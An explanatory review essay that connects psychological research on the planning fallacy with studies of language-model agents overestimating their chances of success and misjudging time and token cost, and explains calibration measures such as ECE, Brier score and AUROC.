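# What planning-fallacy research suggests about correcting AI agents' optimism

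## The planning fallacy and how optimism is measured

The planning fallacy is a common forecasting error in which people predict that their own task will go better than similar past tasks did, even though they know how those went. It occurs in household chores, school assignments and subway construction. Two psychologists named it in the 1970s, and others have since looked for its causes and tested ways to correct it.

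Language models can now carry out long tasks on a computer, and people also ask them to forecast whether the work will succeed, how long it will take, and what it will cost. Like people, the models overestimate their chances of success, so remedies from psychology are an obvious thing to try. Some of these remedies help the forecaster tell which tasks will succeed and which will fail. Others lower estimates that are too high, which does not by itself improve that ability.

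### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US defence research agency that appeared in print in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite long experience of missed schedules. They attributed some of this to wishful thinking, but noted that the error often persists even when underestimates are penalised.

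Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes the outcomes of similar cases, such as the usual sales of novels of that type. A forecaster who bases a prediction on the details of the case and the plan for it takes what they called an "internal approach", now better known as the inside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a later paper on risk taking, describes the inside view as one that "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out, and asks "how long do such projects usually last?" The group of past cases is the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to the neglect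 of distributional information, and proposed a procedure for including it in forecasts.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes encountering the error in his own work. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took another eight years.

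Fox already knew about other teams, but until Kahneman's question he had not connected that knowledge with his own estimate, which was as hopeful as the other estimates. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast here a fluke. He argues for the outside view more generally, because a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

### A stricter definition, and the thesis study

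In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) reserve the term for people who are confident that their own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Someone who has never renovated a kitchen may guess badly without committing the fallacy, because her forecast may not contradict anything she knows. A full test therefore needs the forecast, the forecaster's account of past tasks, and the actual outcome. Roger Buehler describes studies that collect all three in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Students typically acknowledge that they finished past assignments close to the deadline, insist that they will finish the next one well ahead of it, and then finish at the deadline again.

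The best-known figures come from the first of the five studies that Buehler and colleagues published in 1994. An interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three dates: their most accurate prediction, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis was submitted. Four students had still not finished two semesters later, so the averages below cover the other 33, and the percentages cover all 37.

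| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction | Finished in the predicted time | Correlation with actual days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 22.6 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| Best case | 27.4 | 55.5 | 28.2 | 10.8% | 0.73 |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 48.7% | 0.72 |

Students took about three weeks longer than their best estimate. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case where everything went wrong.

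Students who predicted a later date generally did finish later, so their forecasts were informative even though they were too early. Asking for a worst-case date removed most of the bias, cutting the average underestimate from 21.6 days to 6.9, but the typical error did not shrink. Most best estimates had been within five or ten days of the actual date, though some theses came in far later than predicted. The errors in the worst-case dates were spread more evenly, with some students much too pessimistic and others still much too optimistic.

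The thesis study shows that students underestimated how long their work would take, but the strict definition also requires evidence about earlier projects. A thesis is a new kind of project for the student who writes it, and the interviewer did not ask about earlier projects. Buehler and colleagues supplied some of this evidence in a classroom survey, where students reported finishing about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected. A second study found the same bias in familiar tasks, such as essays and bicycle repairs. School projects took 10.7 days on average, compared with a forecast of 5.8.

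### Four predictions that "optimism" runs together

That second study also asked students how certain they were of meeting their predicted date. For school projects, their average certainty was 74%, and 37% met the date. "Optimism" can mean predicting too early a date or being too confident of meeting it, and these are different errors. It can also refer to forecasts of cost and quality.

The chance of success is the probability that the task gets done at all, or passes whatever test defines success. Kahneman's team estimated only how long its project would take. It had never considered that the project might fail, though roughly two in five comparable teams had failed.

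*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) distinguishes performance time, the hours someone spends working on a task, from completion time, the moment the task is finished. Interruptions, competing commitments and procrastination delay completion without adding to the work, and people's forecasts of completion time appear to be more biased than their forecasts of performance time. The thesis study measured completion time.

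Cost or effort refers to the resources a task uses. Buehler and colleagues give the example of the mayor of Montreal, who announced in 1969 that the 1976 Olympics would cost $120 million in total, when the stadium roof alone eventually cost that much.

A forecaster can correctly predict whether and when a project will end and still overrate the finished work. Kahneman's textbook was finished, but by then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

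### What an agent is, and when it gives its estimate

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and instructions. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then reads the result and writes the next action. This loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches its step limit. In much of the research, the task is to fix a bug in a real software project, and automated tests check whether the submitted change, or patch, works.

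The agent's estimate of its chances is a number that the model writes when a prompt asks for one. Researchers ask at different moments.

To have a model judge a task before attempting it, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, give it the task description and let it read the project's files. The model may not change or run anything, because if it could try out a solution, it might judge that attempt instead of the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had a similar problem with short programming exercises. Some models can solve these in hidden reasoning before they answer, so the researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero.

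During the task, Barkan and colleagues ask the agent how likely it is to succeed after every tool use, up to 70 times. Kaddour and colleagues ask when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps are complete. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent attach a number from 0 to 100 to each action for how likely the whole task is to succeed. Hathidara argues that many different routes can lead to success in a long task, so there is no clear answer to whether a single step is "correct".

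The term "self-assessment" covers two different arrangements. Barkan and colleagues ask the agent to reflect on its answer after submitting it. Kaddour and colleagues show the patch to a separate agent that runs on the same model. This second agent has no memory of doing the work and is judging what a system like itself can do.

A single percentage also combines several kinds of uncertainty. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, says an agent may be uncertain about its reading of the user's instructions, its plan, or the outcomes of its actions. For example, an agent that is sure of its code may still have misread the request.

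The other kinds of prediction need their own questions. To test predictions of duration in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked the model how many seconds it would take, then timed it from request to finished response. This is closer to performance time than to completion time, since the model has no other commitments to delay it.

Cost is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and providers bill for. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the agent inspects the software project, divides the work into stages and forecasts its token use without attempting the repair. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask at each step for a lower and an upper bound on the agent's remaining cost. The prompt in *TokenCast* (2026) also covers only the remaining cost once a run is under way.

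Errors in estimating time and cost can go in opposite directions. GPT-5 overestimated its completion times in Garikaparthi's tests and underestimated its token use in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, though the tasks were different.

A forecast of quality would have to predict a graded score, which a pass-or-fail test does not provide. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), for example, a judging agent grades finished coding work from 0 to 2 on up to eleven dimensions. The total weights accuracy at 50%, code quality at 35% and user experience at 15%.

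Part of the human definition of the planning fallacy is that the forecast contradicts a track record the person knows about. An agent usually starts a task with no record of its earlier ones, so unless someone gives it that record, "overconfidence" describes a forecast that is too high better than "planning fallacy" does.

### Four measures and ten tasks

Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance of success to each of ten tasks, and four of them succeed.

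Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. Here it is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the tasks that a well-calibrated agent rates at 80% succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins (Hathidara uses ten of equal width) and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of successes. ECE is the average absolute gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. All ten forecasts in the example fall into one bin, so ECE is also 0.40. But an agent that overestimates its chances on some tasks and underestimates them on others can have zero overconfidence and a large ECE.

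The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Each success contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each failure (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Four of the former and six of the latter add up to 4.00, and dividing by ten gives 0.40. (The match with the other two figures is an accident of the numbers.)

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, all of them ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is what random guessing would score on average. A perfect ranking scores 1.

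In the next case, every estimate is lowered to 40%. For comparison, the table also includes a different agent, which estimates a 90% chance of success for the four tasks that succeed and 70% for the six that fail.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for successes, 70% for failures | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

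The 40% forecasts are perfect on the first two measures and have the best Brier score of the three, but they don't show which six tasks will fail. The agent in the last row sorts the tasks without a mistake, yet it has the worst ECE in the table.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell tasks apart, so it is easy to misread. Hathidara gives a formula that separates the two, in which the expected squared error equals the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, plus the variance of the outcome. For the 80% forecasts, where the true chance is 40%, the first part is (0.80 − 0.40)² = 0.16 and the second is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Lowering every estimate to 40% removes the 0.16, but the 0.24 remains until the forecaster can tell which tasks are more likely to succeed.

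### What a uniform shift can and cannot do

Subtracting the same amount from every estimate can remove the bias, but it doesn't help predict which tasks will fail. The order of the estimates stays the same, and AUROC depends only on that order. Choosing the right amount to subtract also requires knowing the base rate, which in the example is a success rate of about 40%. Using that rate as the estimate for all ten tasks gives the flat forecasts in the second row.

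Kaddour and colleagues check directly whether a new prompt does more than lower the estimates overall, by comparing the drop on tasks that succeeded with the drop on tasks that failed. A larger drop on the failures means that the prompt has brought out some information about the individual tasks, while equal drops mean that it has only shifted the estimates.

AUROC takes many tasks to estimate precisely. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report are about 0.25 wide, half the distance between chance and a perfect score. For estimates taken during a run, a high AUROC may also reflect only how far the run has got. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached an AUROC of roughly 0.8 or more. Hathidara therefore also compares attempts at the same task, at the same step, to see whether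 the agent can recognise an attempt that is going wrong. A pooled score mixes this ability with the ability to recognise a hard task.

A wager shows why both properties matter. Barkan and colleagues offer models contracts that pay a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so a contract is worth taking when the chance of success is above 50%. The agent that rates all ten tasks at 80% accepts everything and loses $2. After its forecasts are shifted to 40%, it declines everything and breaks even, passing up four tasks it could have done. The agent with the perfect ranking also accepts all ten and loses $2, because even its lowest forecast is 70%. Subtracting 38 points from each of its forecasts lowers them to 52% and 32%, so it accepts only the four tasks that succeed and earns $4.

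## Why people are optimistic about their own tasks

Psychologists and economists have offered at least six explanations for the planning fallacy. Planners may ignore the past, explain it away or misremember it. They may strongly want to finish early, or want to impress someone. Or their forecasts may be accurate on average and look optimistic only because people go ahead with the projects with the lowest estimates. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A reminder of past delays should help a planner who ignored them, but do little for one who misremembers them.

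### Planning without looking back

Kahneman and Tversky attributed this optimism to neglect of distributional information, meaning how similar projects have turned out. Buehler and colleagues left 78 students alone with a tape recorder and asked them to say every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, an average of 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the work, such as going to a parent's house to use the computer. Only 3% were about things that might go wrong, and 7% were about the student's own past projects, nearly always ones that had gone well. On average, the students were 83.5% certain of finishing by the predicted time, but only 43.6% did.

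Remarks like these only partly show how people reach a prediction. For example, students seldom mentioned the deadline, yet their predictions correlated strongly with it (0.87). So Buehler and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial, and the computer recorded when they finished.

Before predicting, students in the recall group reported how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments. Students in the connect group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they finished it as far ahead of the deadline as usual. They also described a plausible series of events, based on their past experience, that would lead to that result. The control group answered the questions about the past only after predicting.

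| | Control | Recall | Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average miss in either direction | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished in the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Mentioned past experience while predicting | 2.4% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Correlation with actual days | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Students typically remembered finishing about one day before a deadline. The recall group had just written this down and been told to keep it in mind, but their predictions were about as optimistic as the control group's. Connecting past experience to the tutorial removed the average bias because some students became too pessimistic, which balanced out those who were still too optimistic. The same thing happened with the worst-case dates in the thesis study. The typical error was no smaller, and the apparent gain in correlation between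 predicted and actual completion times was not statistically reliable.

It is also unclear whether the connect group used past experience at all. Few of its members mentioned past experience, and their predictions did not correlate with their own typical finishing times. The exercise may instead have made them imagine a slower course of events or add a margin to their estimates. Buehler and colleagues had no group that imagined a slow scenario without reference to the past, so they could not rule this out. If the students had simply extrapolated from memory, their predictions would have been far too pessimistic, because they finished the tutorial much earlier than they said they usually finished similar work.

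If people are optimistic because they neglect past outcomes, the remedy is to base the forecast on the outside view, meaning how similar tasks turned out. The recall group's results suggest that merely mentioning past outcomes is not enough to correct the optimism.

### Explaining past delays away

A planner can remember every past delay and still believe this time will be different. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who failed to finish her weekend work because her in-laws were visiting. This weekend they are away, so she expects to get everything done. Her explanation of the earlier failure may be true, but something else is likely to interrupt her this weekend.

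The think-aloud study included a test of this idea. After making their predictions, students described and explained one time they had finished a project late and one time a friend had. Four assistants rated the explanations on seven-point scales. They rated the causes students gave for their own lateness as more temporary than those they gave for their friends' (by 0.9 points) and more specific to the one project (by 0.6 points). They also rated students' own lateness as blamed more on outside circumstances, but that difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

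The tutorial experiment produced a similar pattern. Students who finished later than predicted rated their reasons 1.5 points more temporary and 1.1 points more specific than the on-time students rated theirs. The two groups hardly differed in how much they blamed outside circumstances. A student can therefore admit to being lazy that week and still treat the delay as a one-off.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on what people think about. In the think-aloud study, the students chose which failure to describe, and they may have picked unusual ones. In the tutorial experiment, people who finished on time may lead steadier lives, in which case they were right to give stable reasons. Both studies collected the explanations after the predictions, so neither can show that they caused the optimism.

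The account fits the recall group's failure to adjust. A planner who has an excuse for each past delay will not change the forecast after listing them. A count of how often anything went wrong should be harder to dismiss.

### Remembering past tasks as shorter than they were

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued in 2005 that people underestimate how long tasks will take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. People rarely note exactly when a task starts and ends, especially if they do it over several sittings. Someone who remembers a four-hour job as taking three hours will predict three hours for the next one, however carefully they think back.

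Beginners can help test whether people are optimistic because they ignore their memories of past tasks or because those memories are wrong. If people ignore their memories, beginners should be at least as optimistic as anyone else, since they have no experience to restrain them. If the memories are wrong, beginners, who have none, should not show the bias.

Experiments with origami support the memory account. In one, 45 students without watches each folded three paper rabbits. Those who predicted the time beforehand gave a median of 20 minutes but took 11, while those who estimated it afterwards gave a median of 10 minutes but had taken 13.5. In a larger experiment, 544 students folded one, three or nine rabbits. Some then estimated how long this had taken, while others predicted how long three more would take. With practice, both kinds of estimate shifted from too long towards too short,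 but the average size of the error in the predictions fell from 2.9 minutes after one rabbit to 1.4 minutes after nine.

Pianists show the same shift. In an experiment by Boltz, Kupperman and Dunne, pianists overestimated the playing time of a recently learned piece by 48% and of a well-learned piece by 11%, but underestimated that of an extremely well-learned piece by 19%. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reprints a page from the 2005 review by Roy and colleagues that describes the experiment.

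Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler replied that their account makes no prediction in many of the areas where the memory account seems to predict better. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Folding rabbits in a laboratory measures performance time, with no interruptions and nothing else to do, whereas the tutorial experiment asked students for a finishing date a week or two ahead. Those students remembered finishing similar work later than they finished this time, so overly favorable memories cannot explain their optimism. Roy and colleagues answered that underestimation almost certainly has several causes and that the two accounts can coexist. They added that neglect of the past cannot be the full explanation if the memories people could consult are biased.

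If the memory account is right, a measured record of task durations should help where recollection does not. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments in which feedback on actual durations made predictions more accurate, whether the durations were the person's own or other people's.

### Wanting to finish early

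People might also predict an early finish because they want one. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) asked taxpayers when they would send in their returns. On the page that Brunnermeier and colleagues reprint, people expecting a refund predicted they would file a median of 27.6 days before the deadline and filed 15.2 days before it. Those not expecting one predicted 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before. Compared with that group, people expecting a refund predicted they would file almost 11 days earlier but filed only about two days earlier.

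Nobody assigned the refunds at random, so the two groups of taxpayers may have differed in other ways. A laboratory study by the same researchers avoids the problem. Participants did timed practice rounds of making small words out of a larger one, and learned how long each round had taken. The researchers then offered some of them money for finishing faster. Those participants underestimated their time by 9%, while the others overestimated theirs by 5%. Everyone had just seen their own practice times, so faulty memory probably doesn't explain the gap.

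Byram (1997) found the same effect of money in an origami task. Participants underestimated how long the task would take by about a third overall, and they underestimated it most when money was at stake.

In a model by Brunnermeier and colleagues, some optimism is worth having. A person works on a task over two periods. Believing that little work remains makes the first period more pleasant, but it also leads the person to do too little then and leaves too much for the second. Discomfort grows with the square of the hours worked in each period, so splitting the work evenly is the least unpleasant way to do it.

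In the model, let *h* be the hours of work that come up in the first period, with the same amount truly to be expected in the second. Let δ be the weight that the person gives in the second period to the effort they remember from the first. The belief that maximises average well-being over both periods is that the second period will bring only

(1 − δ) / (3 + δ) × *h*

hours of work. Suppose that *h* is 10, so that the whole task takes 20 hours, and that δ is zero. The person believes that only 3 hours 20 minutes of work will be added, and splits the expected total evenly, doing 6 hours 40 minutes now. That leaves 13 hours 20 minutes for the second period. Someone with accurate beliefs would have worked 10 hours in each.

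The model shows how optimism could benefit people, but not that they are optimistic for this reason. It implies that the bias should disappear when a person gains nothing by expecting to finish early, as in a laboratory session of fixed length. The results for the unpaid word puzzlers fit this prediction. But motive explains less well why students in the connect group predicted later dates after a few extra questions, since they had as much reason as the others to want the tutorial over with.

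If desire causes the optimism, rewarding accuracy should reduce it. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, MacDonald set out to test whether a wish for speed increases the bias and a wish for accuracy reduces it. Brunnermeier and colleagues conclude from the published experiments that incentives do have both effects. However, people rewarded for accuracy can pad their estimates and then stretch the work to match, which makes the forecast accurate but the project slower.

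### Impressing others and winning approval

People may also give an early date because it makes them look capable, rather than because they believe it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *A review of optimism bias, planning fallacy, sunk cost bias and groupthink* (2017), written for the UK transport department, calls this self-presentation, a desire to project a positive image that people may act on without realising it.

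Buehler and colleagues tested whether people make optimistic predictions to look good, in their study of essays, bicycle repairs and other everyday tasks. They told some of the 104 students that the purpose was to compare predictions with actual finishing times, and told the rest only that the researchers were interested in what students do. Students who wanted to look good should have been more careful when they knew someone would check, but both groups were equally optimistic.

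This is evidence against deliberate boasting, but the students still gave their predictions to a researcher. Another experiment found no optimistic bias when people predicted anonymously, but Kahneman's textbook team wrote their estimates down privately and were still off by years. The evidence on self-presentation is mixed, at least for small personal tasks.

The motive is clearer for large public projects, where a low estimate can win approval or funding. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, argues that planners understate costs on purpose because their incentives reward it, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. He also thinks sincere psychological error plays a part.

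The Behavioural Insights Team cites a study of 258 transport projects worldwide in which actual costs averaged 28% above the estimates. The overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for fixed links such as bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Nine out of ten projects cost more than planned. A review of large UK public projects found that they took 17% longer than estimated and cost 47% more to build, while their benefits fell only 2% short.

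Overruns alone cannot show whether a planner was lying, because a planner who believes a low estimate and one who gives it to win approval may submit the same figure. Asking for a second estimate in confidence would help to separate them, since the sincere planner would repeat the number and the strategic one would no longer have a reason to keep it low. Training in forecasting would not help someone who already knows the likely cost, but penalties for overruns, or an estimate by someone with no stake in approval, would change what that person reports.

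### Choosing the projects with the lowest estimates

Projects can overrun on average even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose several candidate projects would each cost exactly 100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 120, so the average estimate is correct. If a manager picks the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will usually be 80, and the project will overrun by 20.

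With two candidates, at least one estimate is 80 in three cases out of four, so the chosen estimate averages (0.75 × 80) + (0.25 × 120) = 90. The project still costs 100, an overrun of 11%. With five candidates, the chosen estimate averages 81.25 and the overrun is 23%. These overruns occur without anyone being optimistic, because the manager's choice favors estimates that are too low. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

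A manager can correct the chosen estimate without anyone having to think differently about their own work. One way is to move it towards the average of all the candidates, and further when the estimates are less reliable. If half of the variance among estimates reflects real differences in cost, a project estimated at 20 below the average can be expected to cost about 10 below it. Another way is to ask for a fresh, independent estimate after choosing, because the new estimate played no part in the choice.

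Selection cannot explain the result of the tutorial experiment, because the researchers gave everyone the same task. It may have inflated the bias in the study of everyday tasks, where students chose projects that they intended to finish within a week. That study could include long tasks that students mistook for short ones, but not short tasks that they mistook for long ones. Almost half of the projects were unfinished when the week ended.

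The average underestimate was larger in that study than in the tutorial's control group, but the tasks and deadlines also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of selection. Still, when people choose which tasks to forecast, or which forecasts to act on, some of the apparent optimism may come from that selection.

### Predicting for someone else

Most of these explanations imply that an outsider should be less optimistic than the person doing the work, because an outsider has no delays of their own to excuse and less reason to want an early finish. To test this, Buehler and colleagues had 123 new students each read about one of the 41 members of the tutorial's control group, so that each member had three observers. All three saw the deadline and the date the member had predicted. One also read the member's plans, another read the member's account of when they had finished past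 assignments, and the third read both.

The people doing the tutorial predicted they would take 5.5 days on average, but took 6.8. Observers predicted 8.5 days, which was too pessimistic by 1.7 days, while the people's own predictions were too optimistic by 1.3. The observers' typical error was no smaller than theirs (2.7 days against 1.8, not a reliable difference). The observers' predictions correlated with the outcomes about as well as the people's own did, so observers were no better at telling early finishers from late ones.

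Almost half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with only 2.4% of the people predicting their own tasks. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. The past record only partly explains their caution, because observers who saw the plans but not the record still predicted 8.0 days, compared with 8.8 for those who saw only the record. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the predictions differ because the person doing the task is working out how to finish it, while the observer is judging whether a prediction is believable.

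Other experiments found that people consider a pessimistic scenario when they predict someone else's finishing time, but disregard one when they predict their own. Feeling in control of the task may not explain this difference. In a separate series of experiments, some with real-life tasks, people's sense of control was unrelated to their time estimates, although the Behavioural Insights Team suggests that feeling in control is a reason why people deeply involved in a project are more optimistic about it.

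People may be more cautious about their own tasks if they picture themselves as an observer would. In work that Buehler, Griffin, Lam and Deslauriers published in 2012, participants imagined an upcoming task either through their own eyes or as an onlooker would see it. Wiese and colleagues cite this third-person imagery as a possible way around wishful reasoning, since people who take an onlooker's perspective may be more willing to consider obstacles. Third-person imagery differs from the outside view because it doesn't give people any information about how similar tasks turned out.

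### Where the bias shrinks or reverses

In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate the duration of long ones, both in memory and in prediction. Karl von Vierordt proposed a similar law in 1868 for judgments of past durations.

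Burt and Kemp (1994) found some very large overestimates when they asked students about errands on campus:

| Task | Median actual time | Error in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fill out a biographical form | 1.2 minutes | 306% too long |
| Sort a deck of cards | 0.9 minutes | 245% too long |
| Buy a stamp | 0.7 minutes | 174% too long |
| Find a book in the library | 4.2 minutes | 141% too long |
| Walk a set distance | 2.3 minutes | 4% too short |

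The way researchers ask for estimates can also inflate them. In a second experiment, Burt and Kemp told students that the session would last an hour and had them mark five tasks on a 60-minute timeline. Students overestimated the time needed for an essay-proofreading task by 30% and for a balance sheet by 62%. But 43 of the 50 had filled the whole hour, so they may simply have divided up the time available.

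These results concern minutes of work, whereas the classic planning fallacy concerns completion dates. The basic effect for dates has held up across several kinds of task. Buehler and colleagues asked people about their own work in four studies, and in each one fewer than half finished in the time they had predicted. Wiese and colleagues found the bias again in 2016 when they followed people's tasks through to the end. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite a comparison of Japan with Canada and the United States that found no cultural difference. In *Time Predictions*, a book-length review of the research, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) claim only that people "frequently" underestimate the time they need, and they treat when this happens as a separate question.

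The evidence is less consistent on whether people know which of their own forecasts to trust. In the study of everyday tasks, students who were more certain they would finish by their predicted date were somewhat more likely to do so, with a correlation of 0.29 for school projects. In the think-aloud study, Buehler and colleagues found no significant relation between certainty and finishing on time.

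## How agents misjudge success, time and cost

Language-model agents tend to overestimate their chances of success and underestimate how many tokens a task will use. However, most of them overestimate how long a task will take, predicting minutes for work that takes seconds.

### Confidence before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues published a direct test of success forecasts in February 2026. They randomly drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of fairly large repairs to real software, averaging 107 changed lines across four files. Each of three models attempted every task. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, and another did so after reading the finished patch.

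| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models' predicted success rates were at least twice their actual rates. Gemini's forecasts before starting work were so close to 100% that they could hardly be used to rank the tasks. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%.

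For all three models, AUROC was lower after the work than before it, even though the reviewer could then inspect the solution instead of guessing at it. With 100 tasks for each model, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that it might not know the exact name the setting needed. The agent that read the finished patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

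Asking several models would not have helped much. Before the work, all three models' estimates of the chance of success were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Barkan and colleagues had found the same bias in shorter tasks in December 2025. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python exercises. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which exercises they would solve. There is no human baseline for these exercises, but Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues that used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. In that experiment, models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better.

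### Confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates when a quarter, half and three quarters of an attempt's steps were complete. The agent giving the estimate read the record so far, considered whether the approach was sound and looked for signs of confusion.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
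| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but average confidence in successful attempts stayed within about five points of average confidence in failed ones. Claude's confidence fell more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in attempts that failed (38 points), which is the wrong direction, though the relationship was weak. Gemini may be an exception because its AUROC rose to 0.64, but that figure is based on only 22 successes.

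Three-quarters of the way through the attempts, Claude estimated a 17% chance of success on average, but its actual success rate was 27%. Agents that saw the finished patches estimated 61% on average for the same attempts. Claude's confidence depended heavily on whether it saw an unfinished attempt or a finished patch, and in both cases its estimates did little to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

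Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in several models. They tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. Some models count twice in that total because they ran with different reasoning settings. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting their answers than at the first step, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with a task. The Sonnet models' AUROC, a measure of this ranking ability, rose early in the run and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence initially rose faster in attempts that would succeed than in those that would fail, but the gap later closed. Several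 of the Sonnet models ranked the tasks much better after submitting an answer and reflecting on it.

The two experiments differ in who makes the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model doing the work judges its own progress after every tool use. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a reviewing agent, prompted to look for trouble, reads the record at three points. In the human tutorial experiment, too, observers were more pessimistic than the people doing the task. But the two agent experiments also used different repairs and different Claude models. Neither team varied any of these features alone, so it is unclear which made confidence rise in one experiment and fall in the other.

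### Progress in a simulated home

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models as agents carrying out household tasks in a simulator. The eight models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each attempted 100 tasks, which ranged from simple gestures to chores with several parts, such as eating bread and then reading with the lights on. At each step, the agent received a first-person picture and a written list of visible objects. It reported which parts of the task were complete, predicted which would be complete by the end, and then chose an action.

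In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once without announcing it. For example, it might make the agent drop an object or stop short of its destination. An agent that assumed its actions had worked would therefore often be wrong.

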